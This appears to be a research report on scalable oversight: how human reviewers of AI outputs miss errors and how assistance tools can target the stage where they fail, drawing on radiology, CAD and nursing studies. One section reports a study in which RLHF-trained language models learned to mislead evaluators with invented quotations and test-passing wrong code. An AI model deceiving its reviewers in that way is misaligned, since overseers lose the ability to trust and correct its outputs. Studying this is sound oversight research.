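# Designing AI assistance around the points where human overseers fail

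## Human review of AI outputs and what assistance can be for

Human oversight of AI means that people check what an AI system produces or does, and that their judgement affects how the system learns, whether a company releases it, or whether an action goes ahead. These reviewers miss errors, and researchers have begun to build AI tools to help them. A tool can give the reviewer a ready-made judgement of the output, or it can leave the judgement to the reviewer and support the specific part of checking where people tend to fail.

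### Where people judge AI outputs

During training, people compare or score a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers those people prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). During evaluation, people score a sample of outputs to measure how good the model is, for instance by marking each sentence of an answer as true or false. More recently, people have also been asked to approve the actions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor. The agent proposes an action and waits for a person to allow it. In this report, "overseer" and "reviewer" both mean a person in any of these roles, and "rater" means an overseer whose judgements serve as labels.

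The effect of a reviewer's mistake depends on what the review is for. If one rater misjudges a training example, other raters may outvote them. But if most raters share the same blind spot, the model learns to exploit it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper, that unreliable feedback can reward behaviour that only looks good, such as misleading or flattering answers. When a person reviews an output for approval, there may be no second rater, and one mistake can be enough to let a bad output through.

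In an invented example, a shop's website sends requests to a payment service, which charges customers through an outside card processor. Networks can lose messages, so a missing reply doesn't show whether a charge went through. After ten seconds without a reply, the website sends the same request again. To prevent a retry from charging the customer twice, the website attaches a unique identifier (an idempotency key) to each purchase. The service writes the identifier into its database before it contacts the processor. If a request arrives with an identifier that is already in the database, the service makes no new charge.

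The company now asks a coding agent to store the processor's reference number with every payment. That number exists only after the charge, so the agent moves the database write there and saves the identifier and the reference number together. The code is tidier, but if the processor takes twelve seconds to respond, the website retries after ten, the service finds no identifier in its database, and the customer pays twice. The agent's tests do not catch this because they wait for a request to finish before sending it again. The reviewer receives six hundred changed lines in fourteen files, the agent's summary and a column of passed tests, and has to accept or reject the change.

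### Why review gets harder

An experienced payments engineer with a free afternoon would probably find this fault. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024) treats such cases as central. In these cases, people would eventually understand any single action of an AI system, but the system takes too many actions for anyone to study each one that closely. An organisation therefore has to choose how much human labour to devote to each action, which determines how subtle a fault its reviewers can catch. Delay matters too, since an agent may stand idle while it waits for an answer.

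Reviewers cannot judge other outputs however long they look. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the example of human judges who cannot tell from reading code whether or how it will run. The agenda also describes auditors of AI research agents who do not know the code they are reviewing. Because almost everything these auditors see is fine, they find it hard to stay attentive, which is one cause of approval fatigue.

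Research on supervision under these conditions is called scalable oversight. AISI defines the problem as rewarding desired behaviour correctly when people can no longer judge it efficiently, and the general strategy as reducing hard judgements to easier ones that people make reliably. Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" might merely mean covering many inputs. Their preference is understandable, but if Shlegeris is right, the number of inputs is a good part of the difficulty.

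Jain and colleagues distinguish two ways of using AI in review. In rater assistance, a person makes the judgement while an AI points out flaws or does some of the work, such as searching for evidence. In hybridisation, also called routing, the person and the AI judge separately, and a rule determines whose answer is used in each case. The rule is usually based on the AI's confidence, so its confident answers stand and people handle the rest. A designer can combine the two by giving assistance only on the cases that go to people.

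### Hits, misses and reliance

Anyone who wants to know whether assistance works needs a way of scoring reviewers. Signal detection theory supplies the usual vocabulary. When an output is faulty, a reviewer who rejects it scores a hit and one who accepts it commits a miss. Rejecting a sound output is a false alarm. Two separate things determine how often each occurs. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell faulty from sound, and the criterion is how much evidence the reviewer wants before rejecting. In the standard model, sensitivity is

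d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve.

Suppose one reviewer of code changes catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects 20% of the sound ones, while a colleague catches 50% and wrongly rejects just under 5%. Both have a d′ of about 1.7, so they are equally good at telling faulty changes from sound ones, but the colleague is less willing to reject. If each reviews 1,000 changes, of which 10 are faulty, the first catches eight faults and holds up 198 sound changes, and the second catches five and holds up about 46. Someone who accepted every change without reading it would be right 99% of the time, more often than either reviewer. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure when faults are rare. A rise in hits alone is also weak evidence that a tool helps, because a banner reading "be careful" on every change might produce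 one by lowering reviewers' threshold for rejecting, without making them any better at spotting faults.

Giving reviewers an AI assistant adds two kinds of error, overreliance (following its advice when it is wrong) and underreliance (ignoring its advice when it is right). In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about rater assistance at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) explained how to detect both by splitting the cases by whether the assistant was right. If people do worse with the assistant than without it on the cases it got wrong, they are over-relying on it. If they score below 100% with its help on the cases it got right, that is a sign of underreliance.

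Splitting reviewers' accuracy by whether the assistant is right matters because the average can hide the damage. Suppose an assistant is right on 80 cases out of 100, and reviewers working alone get 70% right both on those cases and on the other 20. With the assistant, they get 90% right where it is right and 40% where it is wrong. Their overall accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but they now fail on 60% of the cases the assistant gets wrong, up from 30%. The company could have had the same 80% by using the assistant's answers without human review.

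This result fails a stricter standard, complementarity, which requires the human and the AI together to do better than either does alone. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) gave an early encouraging sign. People who chatted with an unreliable language model while answering questions from a knowledge test and a timed reading test did substantially better than both the model alone and their own unaided performance. But those were question-and-answer tests, and the behavior of both people and models has changed since. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes it as still an open question whether complementarity is achievable on realistic tasks.

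### Two aims for an assistant

In the payment service example, one kind of tool, called verdict assistance, reads the agent's change and puts a line at the top of the reviewer's screen: "Reject, 85% confident. A retry may charge the customer twice." Its builders want it to reach the same judgement as an ideal reviewer, and they improve it by making its judgements more accurate. The tool may or may not give reasons.

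The other kind, bottleneck-targeted assistance, starts by identifying the step where reviewers fail, then supports that step and leaves the decision to them. For example, reviewers of payment code may know that retries are dangerous but not think of them when reading a list of changed lines. The tool might then send two overlapping copies of the same request to the changed service and display the resulting charges. If reviewers do think of retries but cannot find the relevant lines among six hundred, the tool might instead show the old and new order of operations side by side.

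The verdict has the advantages that it requires no theory of why reviewers fail, covers any fault the AI can recognise, and improves whenever the underlying model does. Its weakness is that when it is "Accept", the reviewer has to decide whether to believe it, and deciding well takes the same knowledge of the change that the reviewer lacked in the first place. Reviewers who copy the verdict can't be more accurate than the assistant. To do better, they need some independent understanding of the case.

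Targeted assistance has its own weakness, because someone must correctly identify the bottleneck. A display of overlapping requests doesn't help a reviewer who has stopped reading, or one who needs to catch a fault in currency conversion. The line between the two kinds of assistance also isn't perfectly sharp, since a screen that shows two charges for one purchase leaves the reviewer little to decide. Bridgers described presentations as more or less leading, and a scale of that sort fits most real tools better than two categories do.

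### From expert systems to AI oversight

This disagreement is older than language models. In the early 1980s, much of the commercial hope for AI lay in expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's reasoning in fields such as medical diagnosis. David Woods, a researcher at Westinghouse, examined the user's role in these systems in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), describing a typical session with an invented but recognisable example. The user starts the session, the machine determines which data it needs, and the user supplies them. The machine then produces a solution, perhaps with a justification, which the user accepts or overrides. In this description, the user has become the machine's interface to the world, fetching data and filtering out bad solutions, but the design gives no support for the filtering.

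Woods thought that people might be bad at filtering the machine's output, and noted that very little was known about how well they do it. Users could work out their own solution and compare it with the machine's, but then the aid saves no effort. The user is also responsible for the outcome, yet in practice can only accept or reject what the machine offers. Woods expected some users to reject everything, and others to stop overriding the machine because the consequences for them of a mistaken override would be too serious.

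Two years later, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an "Intelligent" Machine*, studied an expert system that ran the problem-solving itself and used the human to feed it data. Woods and colleagues, in *Behind Human Error* (1994), a study of how accidents happen, described this arrangement as very brittle once a case had complications, such as unusual conditions or a mistake in following the machine's instructions. They also pointed out that, even if the machine's solution is called "only advice", people are at fault if they ignore it when it is right, if they follow it when it is wrong, or if they rightly distrust it but then fail to solve the problem themselves.

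Woods argued that designers must ask which aspect of diagnosis is the bottleneck, because poor human diagnosis is not reason enough to build a machine that diagnoses. If attention fails, the aid should bring the relevant data forward. If people settle on one explanation too early, the aid should widen the search, and Woods doubted that presenting the machine's own answer would do that. If the workplace is dangerous, automating the decision may be the right course. Woods's test of success was whether the person and machine together outperform either alone, which is complementarity, though Woods did not use the term.

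Most of this was argument, as Woods's system was hypothetical, but some modelling supported it. Woods and Robert Sorkin had analysed an automated monitor that raises alarms and a person who then checks them. The pair could do much better or much worse than the monitor alone, depending largely on the monitor's criterion for raising alarms and the person's workload. A monitor biased towards or against raising alarms quickly lost its value as evidence, even if it was good at telling trouble from normal running. A more accurate AI judge therefore does not automatically make the team of AI and human reviewer more accurate.

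Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, encountered the same problem in training. In 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a paper centred on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. If training depends on the judge, how the judge reasons matters for safety. In a 2024 talk, Bridgers, a cognitive scientist by background, described a fact-checking assistant for raters and a set of design choices that Woods would have recognised. The team could show raters the AI's verdict or withhold it, show all the search results or only the cited evidence, or set out reasoning for several different verdicts. Bridgers had no results to report, but the experiments were published the following year. Jain and colleagues found that verdicts and explanations led raters to over-rely on the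 AI, while evidence alone caused much less over-reliance.

AISI has since turned these questions into a research programme, and recommends starting with Irving and Askell's paper and a 2024 article by Bridgers and colleagues. It assumes that the model under supervision knows more than both the raters and the AI assistants that advise them. If the assistants know less than the model, their verdicts will sometimes be wrong on the outputs that are hardest to judge, which affects how the assistance should be designed. AISI wants to know whether raters rely on such assistance too little or too much, given its accuracy. It also proposes trials in which auditors of AI agents use purpose-built tools on tasks such as finding real vulnerabilities in unfamiliar code. These trials would measure the tools' risks as well as their benefits.

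## The stages at which a reviewer can miss an error

Two reviewers may both approve the faulty payment change, one because they never scrolled to the lines that moved the database write, the other because they read those lines and thought the new order was harmless. To stop the fault, a reviewer has to get through five stages:

1. Availability: the evidence is on the screen or within easy reach. The list of changed lines includes the moved write, but the rule that makes the website retry after ten seconds may sit in another team's code.
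2. Looking: the reviewer reads the relevant lines, out of six hundred.
3. Recognition: the reviewer sees a possible problem in them, namely that a retry arriving during a slow charge will find no identifier.
4. Judgement: the reviewer correctly decides that the problem is real, even though the agent's summary is confident and every test has passed.
5. Action: the reviewer rejects the change, despite a deadline or a habit of approving.

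The chance of catching the fault is the product of the chances of passing each stage:

P(catch) = P(available) × P(looks | available) × P(recognises | looks) × P(judges correctly | recognises) × P(acts | judges correctly).

Each factor covers only the faults that the reviewer has not missed at an earlier stage, so the chance of recognition is the chance that the reviewer recognizes a fault after reading the lines that contain it. The table applies the formula to the payment example with invented numbers.

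| | Available | Looks | Recognises | Judges | Acts | Catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Better recognition | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Perfect judgement | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| More looking, more deference | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

Without help, the reviewer has at least a 0.5 chance of success at each stage but still misses more than three in four faults. Showing the reviewer two overlapping requests raises recognition from 0.5 to 0.8 and brings the catch rate to 0.37. Perfect judgement would add almost nothing, because this reviewer already judges well on the rare occasions when there is something to judge. The last row describes a tool that highlights the risky lines but labels them "low risk". More reviewers look at the lines, but many who notice the problem then defer to the label,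 and the company ends up worse off than with no tool.

Raising a stage's success rate from p to q multiplies the overall catch rate by q/p, so the stage with the lowest success rate offers the most room for improvement. It need not be the stage where the most faults are missed. Of 1,000 such faults, the unaided reviewer misses 100 for lack of evidence, 360 by not looking, 270 by not recognising them, 27 by misjudging them and 12 by not acting. Not looking causes the most misses, but perfect looking would raise the number caught from 231 to only 385, while perfect recognition would raise it to 462. This is because the reviewer would still fail to recognise half of the extra faults they looked at, whereas a fault they recognise has only two stages left, and they rarely fail at either. Most studies report how many misses occur at each stage, which can therefore lead a designer to work on the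 wrong one.

The formula omits false alarms, so any aid needs a second measurement, on sound changes, of how often it leads people to reject them.

The table also leaves out dependence between stages, which is a less obvious omission. Multiplying the factors is valid because each is conditional on the earlier ones, but the table changes one or two and holds the rest fixed, when in real reviews the others may change too. The faults that people overlook without help are probably subtler than the ones they find, so when a tool brings them into view, the faults that reach the recognition stage are harder to recognize on average. Later stages also affect earlier ones, because a reviewer who doesn't think of retries has no reason to look for the lines that affect them.

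### Measuring the stages in radiology

Radiology has the best measurements of where reviewers fail. Missed tumours are often visible on the original image, and an eye tracker can record where the radiologist looked. In 1978 Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked clinicians' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round spots that may be cancer, and sorted the misses into three kinds. In a search error, the eyes never landed on the nodule. In a recognition error, they landed briefly and moved on. In a decision error, they lingered or kept coming back, which suggests that the clinician noticed something and then dismissed it.

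According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019), a gaze within 2.8 degrees of the nodule counted as landing on it, and a threshold of 600 milliseconds separated recognition errors from decision errors. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors, so in most misses the reader had looked at the nodule.

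Calculating the chance of passing each stage from those shares requires the overall miss rate. If the clinicians had missed 30 of every 100 nodules (an invented figure), 9 would have been search errors, so the chance of passing the search stage would be 0.91. Recognition would fail on 7.5 of the remaining 91, a pass rate of 0.92, and decision would fail on 13.5 of the remaining 83.5, a pass rate of 0.84. Decision would then be the weakest stage, and a tool that only pointed at nodules would not address it.

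*Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules* (Rubin et al., 2015) measured the pass rates directly. Thirteen radiologists read 40 lung CT scans, which are stacks of cross-sections through the chest, with 157 artificial nodules added. A nodule counted as searched if the reader's gaze came within about three centimetres of it, and each reader searched between 86 and 143 of them. One reader searched 100 nodules and reported 47 of those, which gives a detection rate of 0.64 × 0.47 = 0.30, the lowest in the study. The best reader found 73%. Readers who searched more of the lung tended to find more nodules, but the correlation was moderate (0.62), so some readers searched widely and still failed to report nodules that their gaze had passed near.

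The stage at which reviewers miss the most errors also depends on the material. Drew, Vo and colleagues (2011), in *Searching in Three Dimensions*, gave five radiologists three minutes for each of twelve shortened lung CT cases. The radiologists' eyes never landed on 46% of the nodules they missed, and landed only briefly on another 44%. Decision errors made up 9% of the misses, compared with 45% in the 1978 study of flat X-rays. The researchers acknowledge that decision errors may have been rare because the inserted nodules were easy to identify once seen. But a scan with many slices also leaves more places unexamined, and a code change of six hundred lines in fourteen files is more like that scan than a single X-ray.

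An eye tracker records only gaze, so researchers have to infer what the reader was thinking. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes a later experiment by Drew and colleagues in which 20 of 24 radiologists failed to notice a picture of a gorilla that was visible across five slices of a lung scan. Their eyes rested on the gorilla for about a third of a second on average. Under the 600-millisecond rule, that is a recognition error, and the label seems right here, since nobody could have seen the gorilla and judged it unremarkable. A long gaze at an ambiguous shadow on a lung is weaker evidence of what the reader was thinking.

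People are also poor at remembering where they have looked. Wolfe and colleagues showed volunteers a scene for three seconds and asked them to click on twelve places where they had looked. Wu and Wolfe report that the volunteers did no better than when they guessed where someone else might have looked. This limits what reviewers can tell an interviewer about a fault they missed, so designers who rely on interviews also need to observe reviewers at work.

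One finding doesn't fit the stages. Radiologists who see a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, for as little as a quarter of a second can tell normal from abnormal more often than chance, yet cannot say where the abnormality is. They can do this even when the image shows the healthy breast of a woman who has cancer in the other one. A software reviewer might likewise reject the payment change because something about it seems wrong, without finding the moved write. The formula counts only errors caught by finding the fault, so it somewhat understates experts' ability to catch errors.

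### Computer marks on mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography was meant to reduce errors at the looking stage. The software marks suspicious spots, and the radiologist decides whether each needs follow-up. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the technology in 1998. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, reports that the FDA required radiologists to interpret the images before seeing the marks and prohibited them from dropping their own findings because the software had not marked them. In principle, these conditions preserve an unaided reading and allow the software only to add places to look.

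In practice, most of the marks were wrong. Advocates of CAD claimed it could increase the share of cancers found by up to 20%, which would mean one extra cancer for every 1,000 women screened. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) estimates that radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find that one cancer, so a tool meant to help them search also required a great deal of judgement.

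Readers often dismissed the software's marks even when they were correct. For *Clinically missed cancer* (2012), Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues collected 300 old mammograms, including 66 on which radiologists had missed a cancer. Eight radiologists read the set with and without computer-aided detection (CAD), and on average they ignored 71% of the correct marks. *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which readers dismissed 46 of 59 lesions that they had at first overlooked and the software had correctly marked.

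Dependence between the stages could explain this. The cancers that a radiologist overlooks are likely to be the ones that look least like cancer, and marking them doesn't change how they look. Readers also see so many false marks that they learn, correctly, to assume any given mark is probably nothing.

In some experiments the marks did raise the number of cancers found, but they also led to more recalls. *Clinically missed cancer* reports a 9.9% rise in sensitivity and a 12.1% rise in the rate at which radiologists would recall women for more tests. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a reader study with 19 radiologists, allows a cleaner check of whether CAD made readers more accurate. The radiologists reread earlier mammograms that had passed as negative, some of them from women who developed cancer before their next screening. CAD raised the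 rate at which they identified the cancer from 32.2% to 42.1% of readings, and the rate at which they recalled healthy women from 16.9% to 23.9%. These rates give a d′, the signal-detection measure of how well readers distinguish the two groups, of about 0.5 both with and without CAD. The readers had become more willing to recall women but no better at telling which of them had cancer.

Part of the difficulty is knowing how much evidence a software mark provides. Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, asked 28 radiologists to estimate the chance of cancer from four facts: how common cancer was in the group, how often the software detected it, how often it raised a false alarm, and whether it had called this mammogram positive. Suppose that 5 women in 1,000 have cancer and the software flags 95% of women with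 cancer and 5% of women without it. It will flag about 5 women with cancer and 50 without, so a positive result means roughly a 9% chance of cancer. Across all the cases in the experiment, the radiologists overestimated the chance of cancer by an average of 30 percentage points, and how common cancer was had no significant effect on their estimates. They overestimated even when the software never missed a cancer and had called the mammogram negative, which meant that the chance of cancer was zero.

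The radiologists saw no mammogram, and clinical work doesn't require them to give percentages. Their overestimates are also hard to reconcile with the behavior of the readers who ignored most correct marks. People may overrate a result when they have no other evidence and discount it when it contradicts what they see.

By 2008, after the US government's Medicare programme had begun paying extra for computer-aided detection (CAD), radiologists used it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 that they read without it in ordinary practice between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that radiologists caught, was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Radiologists found 4.1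 cancers per 1,000 women either way. With CAD they found more in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, but no more invasive ones.

The results for the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD were more troubling. They caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues point to an earlier reader study in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software had left it unmarked. Those radiologists were deferring to the absence of a mark, which the FDA's conditions should have prevented. However, Lehman and colleagues' own study was observational, and they advise caution about this subgroup. It is good evidence that CAD failed to help, but only suggestive evidence that it did harm.

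### Changing the stage, and changing the division of work

According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Interactive use of mammo CAD may improve mass detection*, Nico Karssemeijer, a researcher at Radboud University Nijmegen Medical Centre, argued in 2008 that computer-aided detection (CAD) addressed only failures of perception, although misinterpretation was a much more common cause of missed cancers. Karssemeijer's group built a version that hid its marks until a radiologist clicked on a spot that looked suspicious. The software then showed whether it had marked that spot and how suspicious it rated it.

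In *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013), twelve readers examined 200 cases, once with ordinary CAD prompts and once with the interactive version. On a measure of accuracy restricted to low false-alarm rates, the readers scored 0.57 unaided and 0.62 with interactive CAD, while the ordinary prompts made no difference. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010), an earlier experiment by the same group, found that interactive CAD raised mean sensitivity from 25.1% to 34.8% at low false-alarm rates, with almost no change in reading time.

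This is about as close as the mammography literature comes to a direct test of matching the aid to the stage, and the matching seems to have mattered. The test sets were small, though, and contained far more cancers than real screening does. The result also doesn't clearly favour tools that withhold their opinion, because a suspiciousness score is the machine's own judgement of the spot, shown only after the reader has formed a suspicion. Later experiments on decision support compare showing evidence with showing verdicts much more directly. Interactive CAD also cannot help with a tumour that the radiologist never clicks on.

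Newer software did considerably better in Sweden's MASAI trial. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. It also marked suspicious findings, as CAD had done. With AI support, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

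Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening had a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. CAD had failed to increase sensitivity at the same specificity. The increase this time came from invasive cancers, not in-situ ones. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial's designers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the results showed this. They did not establish that AI lowers the rate, because the confidence interval for the ratio, 0.65 to 1.18, includes 1.

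MASAI tested marks and triage together, with no group that got the marks alone, so the trial can't show how much each contributed to the gain or prove that marks work once the software is good enough. Much of the gain may have come from triage. The AI decided which mammograms got a second reader, which concentrated human attention where cancer was likely. No CAD system in Lehman's data attempted this kind of routing.

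### When the output itself is persuasive

Unlike a tumour, which does not adapt to the radiologist, an AI model whose training rewards human approval may adapt to its reviewers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. People then judged whether outputs from before and after the training were correct, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

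The training barely improved the models' correctness, but people approved wrong outputs much more often. On questions, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward imitated human judgements on that task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it came from general preference data. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Less effort doesn't explain the increase, because evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the training. They also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

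The trained models' errors got past reviewers at several stages. In question answering, the trained model picked out or invented supporting quotations and argued consistently for the wrong option, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched answers partway through. In programming, the trained model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up on reading it and relied on tests. Its wrong programs then passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs also contained fewer of the slips that evaluators habitually looked for, such as reading past the end of a list.

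The three-minute time limit and, for programs, the training reward probably enlarged the effect. The passages ran to about 5,000 tokens, somewhat under 4,000 words, which takes most people around a quarter of an hour to read. In three minutes, evaluators could not look at most of the evidence, so an invented quotation was fairly unlikely to be caught. For programs, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest available tests, which Wen and colleagues chose because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on simple tests. The model could therefore be expected to get better at passing such tests. However, this reward tracked people's actual ratings almost as well as one person's ratings tracked another's. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a model trains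 against hurried reviewers, and a good deal of real feedback comes from reviewers in a hurry.

The models were small even for 2024, and later ones pose a further difficulty. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which removes evidence before review begins.

More evidence doesn't help if people don't use it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians a simulated task in which evidence that an AI was wrong accumulated as they worked. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half not very sensitive. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and then learned at once whether the patient recovered. The labels were worthless because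 the drug worked equally well in both groups.

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. The physicians treated 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but they gave it 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group. Neither their general attitude to AI nor their view of this system's reliability significantly affected whom they treated.

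The physicians had a partial excuse for missing the error. Because they gave more doses to the "high" group, about 19 of those 30 patients would have recovered on average, against about 14 of the 30 in the "low" group. Anyone who only counted recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the error, a physician had to compare treated patients across the two groups, or treated with untreated patients within each group. Physicians who followed the label left only about three patients in the "high" group untreated, and so had less evidence that the AI was wrong.

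The excuse is weaker in the second experiment, where the drug had no effect and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians left about 19 of the 30 "low" patients untreated, and most of those patients recovered. The physicians still rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the "high" group and 47.2 for the "low" group.

These laboratory tasks included no case histories or information about whether the AI had passed earlier tests, and Vinas and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to hospitals. Physicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, which is usually sensible. The experiments also had no group without labels, so they don't show how well physicians would have judged the drug on their own. Nor do the ratings show which stage failed, because a physician who never noticed the untreated patients recovering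 would have given the same answers as one who noticed but trusted the label more.

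## Finding the failure points by cognitive task analysis

To find out where reviewers fail, it is worth asking them what help they want, but their answers are a poor basis for design. A reviewer who never thought of retries doesn't know that retries were the problem, and will probably ask for something else, such as a shorter summary. Reviewers who do catch such faults often can't explain how.

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, warn that researchers can't expect people to explain accurately why they made a decision. For example, the commanders of fire companies in Klein's early work usually thought of only one course of action, which they recognised as fitting the fire in front of them. They imagined carrying it out and changed it if they saw a problem. Asking them which options they had compared would have invited them to describe a comparison that never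 took place.

Some valuable expert knowledge is easy to state but appears in no manual. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the storeys she could see. If fog still hid the tenth floor at ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch.

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for finding the cues, judgements and difficulties in skilled work. Interviewers ask more about particular cases than general questions such as "How do you review code?", because people can often describe what they saw and did even when they can't state the rule they followed. The researcher then infers the rule, and may get it wrong.

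### The critical decision method

In the critical decision method, which Klein and two colleagues published in 1989, the interviewer first asks for a real incident in which the person's judgement mattered. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, asked neonatal intensive care nurses for up to three incidents: one in which they rightly suspected a certain bowel disease (a hit, in signal detection terms), one in which they wrongly suspected it (a false alarm) and one in which they missed it (a miss). People rarely have a story to tell about the fourth outcome, correctly passing a sound case, so researchers can learn little from interviews about how often reviewers let good work through.

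Next, the interviewer and the interviewee build a timeline of the incident and correct it together. Suppose a payments engineer describes rejecting a change last month that was much like the faulty one. The engineer read the agent's summary, saw that the tests had passed, opened the payment file, stopped at the call to the card processor, searched the website's code for its retry rule, and rejected the change.

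The interviewer then looks for the points on the timeline where the person's view of the situation shifted, and asks about each one. The engineer's view shifted at the call to the processor, so the interviewer asks what the engineer saw there, what they had expected to see, and where they got the information. Hoffman's short version of the method also includes questions about any advice the person consulted ("guidance"), such as why they looked at it and how they knew whether to trust it. These questions need almost no change to suit an AI-written summary. The engineer might reply with a general rule, that anything the company needs to remember has to be in the database before its software contacts an outside firm. They might not have mentioned this rule if asked how to review code.

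Finally, the interviewer asks what someone with less experience would have missed. The engineer might say that a newer colleague would check whether the service still saved the identifier, see that it did, and move on. The colleague would look at the right line but not recognise the problem, so a tool that only highlighted the line would not help.

### What the neonatal nurses knew

The best-known result of the method comes from a 1993 study by Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter. Experienced nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a premature or sick newborn was developing a life-threatening infection even before blood tests came back positive. According to Kahneman and Klein, the nurses at first could not describe how they made these judgements. The researchers took them through specific incidents and drew out a range of cues and patterns. Some had not yet appeared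 in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who reasoned from general training might have read these as reassuring.

Crandall and another colleague, Gamblian, had meanwhile confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a course for new nurses, which spread widely. The replication is good evidence that the cues were not just one ward's habits. The course's spread is weaker evidence, since a hospital can adopt a course without knowing whether it helps nurses detect infections sooner.

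Militello's study two years later shows in more detail what such interviews produce. It concerned necrotising enterocolitis, a disease in which part of a newborn's bowel dies. It kills 20 to 40% of the infants who get it, and its early signs look much like those of an immature digestive system. Militello interviewed 14 nurses whose managers had named them as experts in assessing patients, and five nurses with one to three years in intensive care. Each interview lasted an hour and a half to two hours. The transcripts contained 117 points at which a nurse's assessment shifted. For each, a coder recorded the cues, how worried the nurse was, whether the nurse suspected the disease, and what the nurse did. A second coder checked a fifth of them. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the coders' agreement was about 0.8 on cues and on level of worry but only 0.5 on the nurse's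 actions.

The nursing textbooks listed most of the signs but put early and late ones together, and concentrated on the abdomen. The nurses sorted the signs into three groups:

- Early signs in the gut, such as a swelling abdomen, milk left in the stomach, or traces of blood in the stool that only a test reveals.
- Signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, or more frequent pauses in breathing and slow heartbeats.
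- Late signs in the gut, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen or visible blood in the stool.

An experienced nurse who saw one or two early gut signs started watching for more. If two or more appeared with signs of infection, the nurse usually called a doctor or the nurse in charge so that they could stop feeding the infant. Any late sign was an emergency. At the third of four levels of worry, nurses mentioned breathing pauses and slow heartbeats in 25 of 43 assessments and a swelling abdomen in 19. The most common cue at that level was therefore outside the part of the body the textbooks stressed.

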